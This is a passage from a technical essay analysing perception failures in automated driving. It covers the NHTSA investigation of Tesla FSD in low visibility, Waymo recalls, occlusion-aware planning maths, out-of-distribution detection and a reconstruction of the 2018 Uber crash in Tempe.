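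On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and is reviewing six more incidents that may be related. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall.

Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

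Nine crashes among millions of cars are weak evidence of how often the monitor fails. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and how many times the monitor worked.

The published findings also don't show whether the cameras recorded nothing usable of the vehicles ahead or captured a faint outline that the network missed. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed image, it could detect faint differences that image processing would have removed, but not a difference between two pixels that had both reached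 their maximum value.

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 questions, and the answers to several would help settle these points. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for video of the crashes and for the time between an obscuring condition first appearing, the system recognizing it and the driver being warned. Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, though the title alone proves little about what Tesla's engineers concluded.

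Tesla has publicly claimed more than its monitor's record would support. NHTSA asked the company whether several of these claims were accurate, including a post on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for six more weeks on eight questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of late November 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor a recall over this defect appears to be public.

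Two later events are only loosely related to the case. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was in use or that visibility was a problem. In November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15. It promised better speed handling in bad weather in its release notes, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces. Slowing down in fog is the right kind of change, but the notes include no speeds or test results.

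### Monitoring the sensors themselves

A degradation monitor has an easier task than a hazard detector in one respect, because it only needs evidence that the cameras would miss a vehicle if one were there. Fog, for example, reduces the contrast of lane markings, shortens the distance at which the network first detects other cars, and causes the system to lose track of objects sooner than it should.

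The designer then has to choose a threshold. Suppose dense fog or blinding glare affects one minute of driving in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 1,000 minutes it gives about one correct warning and ten false ones. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a monitor, and if it also slows the car, the false alarms cause needless braking. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fog and glare.

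Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any evidence of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It also requested the monitor's counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and details of any changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. The counts would show whether Tesla accepted missing fog more often in exchange for fewer interruptions.

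One measurement can also have several causes. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that counts the distinctive points detected in a camera image. The count drops when a robot faces a featureless surface, but damage to the camera could also lower it. The paper's method predicts the distribution of test results under each possible fault, compares them with the actual results, and updates the probability of each fault.

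The robot can also act to tell the causes apart. If it turns towards rough ground, an undamaged camera should find many points again, but a damaged one may not. Han and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to score each possible movement by how clearly it would distinguish the faults, then subtract a penalty for straying from the mission. They demonstrated this with a space robot that adjusted its orientation to distinguish sensor damage, fast-changing scenes and poor visual conditions. The method assumes only one fault at a time, but a car can have a dirty lens in fog. A car on a motorway also can't turn away from the road to test its camera, but it can change the exposure or compare images from overlapping cameras.

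### Adding a different kind of sensor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by arguing that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Jalopnik quotes both arguments and objects that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is largely true of radar in fog, but it overstates how well lidar works there, because fog droplets scatter lidar's light as they do visible light.

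In his first argument, Musk raises a real difficulty, which is that two sensors can disagree. Suppose a camera misses one hazard in 100 and a radar misses one in 50, and the misses are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one hazard in 5,000, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes for few false alarms but misses about 3% of hazards, more than with either sensor alone. A radar that often mistakes gantries for lorries could therefore make a car perform worse in clear weather. Designers can avoid this by relying more on the radar when the camera's view deteriorates, but that again requires a working degradation monitor.

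The comparison with human drivers is inconclusive. People can slow down when they notice that they cannot see, but they also crash in fog, and radar could detect cars they would miss.

The case for adding sensors is weakest where it assumes that they fail independently. If a common cause, such as mud over the whole front of the car, makes both the camera and the radar miss one hazard in 500, the combined miss rate rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 455. Two cameras side by side share nearly all their weaknesses, while a camera and a radar share fewer. But even a perfect set of roof-mounted sensors would miss a child hidden behind a van.

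Extra sensors also cost money and add weight, which matters especially in spacecraft. The Japanese lunar lander Resilience hit the Moon hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder began giving wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres of the descent. Han and colleagues cite the landing as a reason to monitor perception. Their alternative to a second instrument is *analytical redundancy*, in which software compares a measurement with the value predicted from the machine's known motion. If a lander is descending at 50 m/s and its reported altitude jumps by a kilometre within a second, the reading is almost certainly wrong. A slow drift is harder to catch because errors in the prediction can hide it.

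### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

Waymo said that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed, but the comparison is the company's assessment of its own crash.

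If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², hitting the child at 6 mph instead of 14 mph corresponds to braking about a quarter of a second sooner. This is a benefit, since a slower impact usually does less harm. But the comparison covers only what happens after the child becomes visible, and an attentive human might have approached the SUV more slowly, at 10 mph.

Driving slightly slower could have prevented the collision, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and the car had already lost most of its energy when it hit the child. If Waymo's figures are accurate, a car that started at about 16 mph, with the same reaction time and braking force, would have stopped just before the point of contact. The figures are rounded and the child was moving, so this calculation cannot show that 16 mph would have been safe. If she had emerged a metre closer to the car, the safe speed would have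 been lower.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 29 January. It is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, as Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* raises the question of whether 17 mph was a responsible speed to begin with, whatever the posted limit.

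As in the earlier example of the child behind the delivery van, the car had evidence that someone might emerge: the SUV, the crossing guard, the other children and the time of day. The crash counts as a misinterpretation only if that evidence justified a speed low enough to avoid hitting the child.

### Planning for people who may be hidden

A planner can treat space that the sensors cannot see as possibly occupied. *Set-based* methods ask where a hidden road user could be, while *probabilistic* methods also ask how likely it is that someone is there. A simple set-based planner repeats these steps several times a second:

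1. Trace the sensors' lines of sight and mark every part of the road and pavement as seen or hidden.
2. Remove hidden areas that nobody could have reached. If the pavement behind a van was visibly empty half a second ago, only someone who could have got there since then matters.
3. Assume that a person may be standing anywhere in the remaining hidden area, and set an upper limit on how fast that person can move.
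4. Expand the hidden area at that speed to find everywhere the person could be after 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on.
5. Test the planned path. At every point, the car must be able either to stop before it reaches the expanded area or to get past before anyone could step in front of it.
6. If the path fails the test, try a lower speed or a path further from the obstacle.

For a single parked van, steps 4 and 5 reduce to a short formula. Let $w$ be the sideways distance from the edge of the hidden area to the car's path, and $v_p$ the person's top speed. Someone who emerges reaches the path after $T = w/v_p$. A car closer than $vT$ gets its front past before the person arrives. A car further away has to stop, and the hardest case is a person who emerges when the car is just over $vT$ away. The car can stop in that case if

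$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vT, \quad \text{which gives} \quad v \le 2a(T - t)$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the speed limits beside the van are:

| Distance from hidden area to car's path | Person walks at 1.5 m/s | Person runs at 3 m/s |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 m | 6 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 2 m | 10 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 18 m/s | 6 m/s |

A limit of zero means a car 1.5 metres from the van can never pass it under this rule. Designers call such a planner over-conservative, and a robotaxi that stopped beside every parked van would be useless. Moving the car another 1.5 metres from the van raises the limit from 0 to 6 m/s. Reducing the delay to 0.2 seconds and braking harder, at 8 m/s², raises the limit at 1.5 metres from 0 to 4.8 m/s. With the same delay and braking, a car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) satisfies the rule only if the hidden area ends at least 2 metres from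 its path.

The time lost depends on the street. A car that slows gently from 50 km/h to 6 m/s for a 20-metre stretch beside one van, then speeds up again, loses about four seconds. On a 500-metre street lined with parked vans, the journey takes 83 seconds instead of 36. The guarantee covers only people who move no faster than the assumed maximum speed, and it does not cover someone who runs into the side of the car.

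Probabilistic planners accept some risk in exchange for speed. As a simple model, suppose that the cost of a slow passage is $A/v$, that a child emerges with probability $p$, and that the harm from a collision grows with the square of the car's speed. The planner minimises

$$L(v) = \frac{A}{v} + p\,B\,v^2, \quad \text{so} \quad v^* = \left(\frac{A}{2pB}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $B$ sets the weight of the harm. If $p$ rises eightfold, the best speed halves. A car that passes a van at 12 m/s on an ordinary street should therefore pass it at 6 m/s where children are eight times as likely to run out. This gives the planner a way to use the crossing guard and the school timetable, which the basic set-based rule ignores. However, the answer depends on an estimate of $p$ for an event so rare that the data may contain few examples, and on someone's judgement of how many seconds of delay are worth a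 given risk to a child.

Both kinds of planner also apply to fog, where the hidden area begins at the limit of detection. If a stationary car may be there, the speed limit for a range of 30 metres is 16 m/s, as before. On a narrow road, an oncoming car may need half of that distance to stop, which lowers the limit to about 10.7 m/s.

These methods work only if the software distinguishes space observed to be empty from space it could not observe. A lidar beam that returns from a wall 40 metres away is good evidence that nothing blocks the line in between. A camera-based detector that detects no vehicles in fog provides no such evidence, because its output may be the same for an empty road and for a stopped lorry. If the software records both results as free space, the vehicle will drive into the fog at full speed. The planner's map therefore needs a separate value for "unknown", and the degradation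 monitor has to mark more of the map as unknown as visibility gets worse.

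## How a system misreads a scene when it lacks a concept

Even when a sensor records a hazard clearly, the software has to identify the object and predict what it will do. It can use only the distinctions that its designers and training gave it. If it lacks the one it needs, it puts the object in a category it does have, and the car acts on that classification.

### Why a fixed label set forces a choice

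Suppose a network can label an object as a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist. It computes a score $a_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 give about 73% for car, 16% for pedestrian and 11% for cyclist. If a loose horse walks onto the road, little in the image matches any of the labels, and the scores might drop to −8, −9.5 and −9.9. Each score is exactly 10 lower, which divides every term in the formula by about 22,000. That common factor cancels out, so the percentages stay the same, and a planner that receives only these percentages will treat the horse as a probable car.

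The percentages measure each label only relative to the others, so they don't show how little evidence there was for any of them. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading a percentage as the probability that the network is right, because the formula assumes a closed world in which one of the listed labels must apply.

The scores still contain the lost information. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) combines them into an *energy*, $E = -\ln \sum_j e^{a_j}$, which falls as the scores rise. It is about −2.3 for the car above and 7.7 for the horse. In a real example, a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so the sum inside the logarithm was about 60 times larger for the familiar image. High energy only suggests that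 an image is unfamiliar, because the usual training penalty stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount and so does not directly reward high scores for familiar objects.

A perception system sometimes cannot confidently label an unfamiliar object. The model in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) drew boxes around a rubbish bin and a vending machine but could not label them reliably, which left a sign that something was wrong. After the researchers tuned a confidence threshold, the model's recall for unknown objects was 0.71, so it missed about three in ten. Other detectors score each label separately. If an object scores low on every label, such a detector usually discards the box, and the object does not appear on the list of obstacles.

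### Four kinds of missing concept

A system may lack a concept for a kind of object, a state, a relation between objects or an expected behaviour. Waymo has recalled its software after failures that plausibly fit each of these gaps, although its recall reports give more detail about what the cars did than about why they did it.

In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists the conditions for such a collision. The pole had to be in the car's path and within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map and nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The perception system also had to give the pole a low "damage score", which the report does not define but which presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. If so, recognizing the pole would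 not have been enough, because the car also had to classify it as something it must not hit. Waymo updated the software and added hard road edges to its map, which can keep a car away from a pole even when the score is wrong.

A system may not distinguish one road condition from another. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). To act safely, a car needs to distinguish a wet road from an impassable one. Part of the input may be missing here, since muddy water hides its depth. But an ideal interpreter would recognize that it could not judge the depth and would stop.

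A clear case of a missing relation occurred in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards at an angle so that it stuck out into the lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup the same way. Neither car had passengers, both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

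Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted for 444 vehicles, adds that the towed vehicle's rearmost axle had a significant steering angle. Since the pickup faced backwards, the wheels on that axle were probably its front wheels, turned to one side. They would have held the pickup off to the right instead of letting it follow the tow truck.

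Neither document describes the path that the software predicted, and the cause field in the filing is blank. A simple motion model shows how the error could arise. Suppose the model assumes that a vehicle travels in the direction it points, as vehicles nearly always do. If the pickup moves at 10 m/s and is angled at 20 degrees to the road, the model predicts that it will move left at 3.4 m/s. A pickup that intrudes one metre into the lane should then be gone in 0.3 seconds, so the car behind would not need to brake. But the tow truck is pulling the pickup straight ahead, so at the next update the pickup is still in the lane, and the model again predicts that it is about to leave.

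An ideal interpreter would have recognized after a second or two that the pickup never moved left, so the system misinterpreted the scene. Two collisions within a few minutes also suggest a systematic error, because a random misreading would be unlikely to recur so soon in another car. It is less certain that the system lacked the relation "under tow", since it might have avoided both collisions without that concept by giving the pickup's measured motion more weight than its orientation. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later but has not explained which approach it took.

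A system can also recognize an object and its state but predict its behaviour wrongly. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. While a car waited, the software could determine that it was in the bus's way and should move. It should have predicted that the bus would stay put while its stop arm was out.

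Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, and no collisions. The company says the update stops the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying still for the bus, which sounds like a change to a decision rule. The failure may therefore have another explanation, since a better rule could have kept the car stationary even with the wrong prediction. The August release also shows that new software can introduce such a failure, since the feature for making way had existed before without causing it.

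### From label to motion model to plan

A wrong label often causes harm by making the forecast wrong. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the tracking software uses separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects, according to the *multi_object_tracker* documentation. The prediction module, described in *map_based_prediction*, also needs a label to predict where an object will go. The planner then looks for a route that avoids the predicted paths. A labeling error therefore passes through tracking, prediction and planning, none of which uses the image again.

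*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with a widely used forecasting model. When the input correctly labelled a vehicle as a car, the predicted paths were orderly. When the input labelled the same vehicle as a pedestrian, the predictions spread out sharply, which could make the automated car change its plan suddenly. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car can be worse, because a stationary car at the roadside will probably stay where it is, but a waiting pedestrian may step out. In one recording, the software made this mistake with a pedestrian who was waiting beside the vehicle to cross.

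Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely label changed for 2.1% of the road users in a large dataset from the company Lyft while the car was tracking them. Most switches were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 were between two known classes. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so most were not momentary flickers. A switch can disrupt the forecast of an object's movement if the software discards the object's history along with its old label. Investigators documented this problem after an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Autoware reduces it by running its pedestrian and bicycle models on the same object at once.

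Systems can also pass all the label probabilities to the forecast instead of just the top label. Suppose an object by the kerb has the softmax output above, one pedestrian in 50 in that position steps out, and a car there stays parked. A planner that receives only "car" drives on. One that also receives the 16% for pedestrian calculates a chance of 0.16 × 0.02, or 0.32%, that someone will step out. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, as in the earlier example, the planner should brake whenever that chance is above 0.1%, so it should brake here.

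Ivanovic and colleagues built a forecaster that works this way, and it improved predictions for uncertain objects. But its advantage depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and in the Lyft data the top label's probability averaged more than 90% even though labels sometimes switched. The method also can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. If the 16% comes from the horse with scores near −9, it doesn't help predict whether the animal will step out.

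Whether a wrong label is dangerous depends on the driving situation. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define a hazardous misperception as a driving situation paired with a pattern of errors that would cause a crash in it. Failing to detect an oncoming car over several frames is hazardous if the vehicle is about to turn left across its path, but the same failure may do no harm if the car is far away. Labelling the horse a "car" could be harmless if the horse is in the lane ahead, since the vehicle will brake for either. The same label is dangerous if the horse is beside the road, because it might bolt where a car would stay parked.

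### What an "other" class assumes

Adding an "other" label for everything else removes the forced choice, but the system still has to assume how an "other" object moves to forecast where it will be. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s and needs 23 metres to stop, and its software can only label three objects "other". A shopping trolley rolls towards the car's path at 3 m/s, starting 6 metres to the side when the car is 28 metres away. A vending machine and a deer each stand 3 metres from the path. The deer bolts towards the path at 3 m/s when the car is 14 metres away.

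| Assumed motion of "other" | Rolling trolley | Vending machine | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | Collision | Drives on correctly | Collision |
| Keeps its measured velocity | Brakes in time | Drives on correctly | Brakes too late |
| May move in any direction at up to 5 m/s | Brakes in time | Slows for no reason | Has already slowed |

The last assumption is the safest, but it makes the car slow beside every bin and bollard, much as a set-based planner slows beside every parked van. Using the measured velocity is a reasonable compromise for things that roll or drift, but it fails for anything that can start moving by itself. To handle those cases, the system needs at least the concept of an animal.

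By default, Autoware's tracker estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass it on to other modules. If a later module treats the missing velocity as zero, it will treat a rolling trolley as stationary. A plausible reason for the default is that the outlines of unknown objects are often vague and shift between frames, so a bush may seem to move. A car that relied on such readings would brake needlessly. To avoid false unknowns, Autoware also merges unknown detections into a nearby object travelling faster than 5.5 m/s. This makes sense for stray laser points around a lorry, but it might also absorb a real object close behind the lorry.

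### Why training may never create the concept

The most obvious cause is a missing label. Salay and colleagues define a misperception as any output that differs from the correct answer for the task, so a network that classifies scooter riders as pedestrians makes no error if the annotation rules do the same. The network's inner layers may still respond to the scooter's wheels, because the wheels help it draw the box, but none of its outputs can indicate that the wheels are there.

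A class can have a label but too few examples. Ivanovic and colleagues published a second dataset, from Tokyo, in which motorcycles make up 0.3% of road users and cars 82%. If a classifier called every motorcycle a bicycle, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. The detector used to collect the data scored 0.75 for cars and 0.80 for pedestrians on a common measure of detection quality, but only 0.50 for motorcycles and bicycles. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored 0.49 for large vehicles, which were three times as common as pedestrians.

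Even with plenty of examples, the training penalty may not favor the distinctions that matter. With cross-entropy, the standard penalty for classifiers, a network that gives the right label a 10% probability incurs a penalty of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, whichever wrong label it chose. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the penalty does not reflect this. Training therefore does not prioritize correcting the more dangerous confusion when the network's capacity is limited.

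Finally, the network may learn a *shortcut*, a feature that gives the right answer on the training data without capturing the concept. Suppose nearly every pedestrian in the recordings is upright and on a pavement or crossing. A network could learn to recognize human bodies, or to expect a pedestrian wherever a tall, narrow shape appears in one of those places. If the two rules give the same answer on 99.9% of the test images, their scores will barely differ. But the second rule would miss a person kneeling in the road to change a tyre. The brake light in the earlier dashboard example is also a shortcut, though there the network used it to choose an action.

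Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. Guitars in photographs usually appear with people, so the context apparently outweighed the animal's shape. They also describe *underspecification*, in which two networks perform equally well by the training measure but have different weaknesses. To find out which rule a network has learned, engineers need images that break the usual association, such as people in unusual postures and places, rather than more images of the same kind.

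### Whether end-to-end models escape

Some newer driving systems use a single *end-to-end* network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. If the network has no list of labels, it doesn't have to classify a horse as a car, and it can respond to the animal's size, speed and position without naming it. This is an advantage over a system that passes on only one label. Such a network might have helped with the towed pickup, because it could have learned to follow the truck's actual motion.

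But the label list is only one of the causes. An end-to-end network that learns from recorded driving still has few examples of horses, is still trained with a penalty that may not reflect danger, and can still rely on shortcuts. The causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues describe does not depend on object labels either. The 2025 *LEAD* experiments offer more recent, though indirect, evidence that what such a network learns still depends heavily on its training signal. The same end-to-end network drove much better on long simulated routes after the researchers changed the demonstrations it learned from. The experiments did not test unfamiliar objects, so they can't show whether an end-to-end network handles them better than a system with labels would.

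To test this directly, researchers could remove every example of one kind of road user from a set of recordings, train both kinds of system on the rest, and compare how they drive when that road user appears. Without such results, it is premature to claim that end-to-end models avoid the problem. A missing concept is also harder to find in these models. Ivanovic and colleagues noted in 2021 that such methods take an object's class into account only implicitly, so engineers can't simply change the label and see how the forecast changes.

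### Whether ontological uncertainty is a separate type

Engineers commonly divide uncertainty into two types. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness that remains within a given model, such as whether a pedestrian will turn left or right. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as not knowing how often a detector misses cyclists. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) add a third type, *ontological* uncertainty, which they define as complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system. They give the example of a model of two planets whose orbits suddenly stop matching its predictions because of a third planet the model omits. More precise measurements of the first two planets would not fix the model.

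Their driving example is a camera that can report only cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something unknown. When the object is unknown, the camera reports nothing in 70% of cases. By Bayes' rule, if an object is present but the camera reports nothing, the chance that it is of an unknown kind is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.045 + 0.3 \times 0.045 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

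where 0.045 is the rate at which the camera misses a car or a pedestrian. So although unknown objects are only a tenth of the total, they account for most of those that go unreported.

The table behind this calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes that the camera never labels an unknown object outright as a car or a pedestrian, but closed label sets can produce that error, as the house number with 99% confidence shows. The probabilities for unknown objects also add up to 0.9 instead of 1, without explanation. If the missing 0.1 belonged under "car", about one reported car in 55 would be something else.

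The example also shows why the third type of uncertainty is hard to separate from epistemic uncertainty. By giving unknown objects a probability of 10%, the analyst has turned an unknown unknown into a known unknown. Whether 10% is the right figure is a matter of ordinary epistemic uncertainty. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between the two types is blurred. They suggest telling them apart by how surprising a new observation is, but surprise is a matter of degree. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes only two types of uncertainty.

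The best reason to keep the third type is that it needs a different remedy. If engineers keep the labels "car" and "pedestrian" and collect more images, the network gets better at telling the two apart, but no amount of data lets it correctly label the other 10% of objects. Engineers can reduce that error only by adding labels. Gansch and Adee therefore recommend more observation for epistemic uncertainty, and a broader analysis of the domain and a larger model for ontological uncertainty.

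The distinction therefore depends on the model, but it does not require a third kind of probability. Statisticians already call a model *misspecified* if no amount of data can make it correct. The classification can also change as the model changes. Scooter riders are a source of ontological uncertainty while the label list omits them. Once engineers add the label, the uncertainty about how reliably the network recognizes them is epistemic. Even a network that recognizes every rider can't predict with certainty which way one will turn.

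## Two crashes reconstructed: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had a label for pedestrians but never applied it to her. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco tracked a pedestrian correctly for about 35 seconds, until another car hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The published records of both crashes are detailed enough that we can ask, at each stage, whether an ideal interpreter with the same sensor data would have acted safely.

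### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with lidar, radar and cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, and the woman was walking across the road from the median on its left. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

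| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Earlier positions used? | Predicted path |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | No | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | No | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Switches between the two paths above |
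| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | No | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | No | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | No | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

The software predicted each object's path from its recorded positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new.

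When the software relabelled the woman, it discarded most of the evidence that she was crossing the road. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when the radar first detected her, and the middle of the car's lane was about 40 feet from it, so she walked about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres a second. Between the first lidar detection and 2.5 seconds before impact, she moved more than 4 metres sideways, which a bicycle riding along the lane would not do. But the software had relabelled her only a tenth of a second before the end of that period, so it was using only about the last 16 centimetres of her walk. It predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

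At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. The software again treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (*jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes). In an emergency the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. Uber added the pause because it was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

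After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Why the software did not expect her to cross

The NTSB found that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting that person as a pedestrian. In Tempe, the software did not assign the pedestrian a crossing goal or consistently classify them as a pedestrian.

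This is a missing expected behaviour, one of the four kinds of missing concept. A missing relation may also have contributed, since a person pushing a bicycle combines two of the software's labels and moves like neither a cyclist nor a car. This could plausibly explain the changing labels, though the investigators do not give this explanation.

The NTSB also says that, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its two reports don't explain how her location could have affected the label, but they do describe the rules through which it affected the forecast.

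People at Uber expected jaywalkers. The company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and their training included motorized pedestrian dummies. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber left the operator to handle this known danger, and the NTSB faulted the company for not managing the risk created by the software's limits.

### What could have prevented the Tempe crash

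If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted the collision 4.2 seconds before impact. By then the lidar had been detecting her for a second, and the car was about 80 metres away. At 1.6 metres a second, she would enter the car's lane in about 3 seconds and still be there when it arrived. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of the software's limit, would have stopped the car in time without counting as an emergency. The braking force could build up only slowly, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its limits and had to start braking by about 2.2 seconds before impact.

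Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software used a short history and still predicted that the "vehicle" would follow its lane. A longer record of sideways movement would have helped only if the software had given it more weight than the goal it assigned to objects labeled as vehicles.

If the software had braked for any object in the car's path, whatever its label, it would have started braking 1.5 seconds before impact, when it first placed the pedestrian partly in the path and the car was about 28 metres from her. Under the software's own braking limits, the car would still have hit her at close to 30 mph. With the Volvo's full braking, which police tests put at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), the car could have stopped just short of her.

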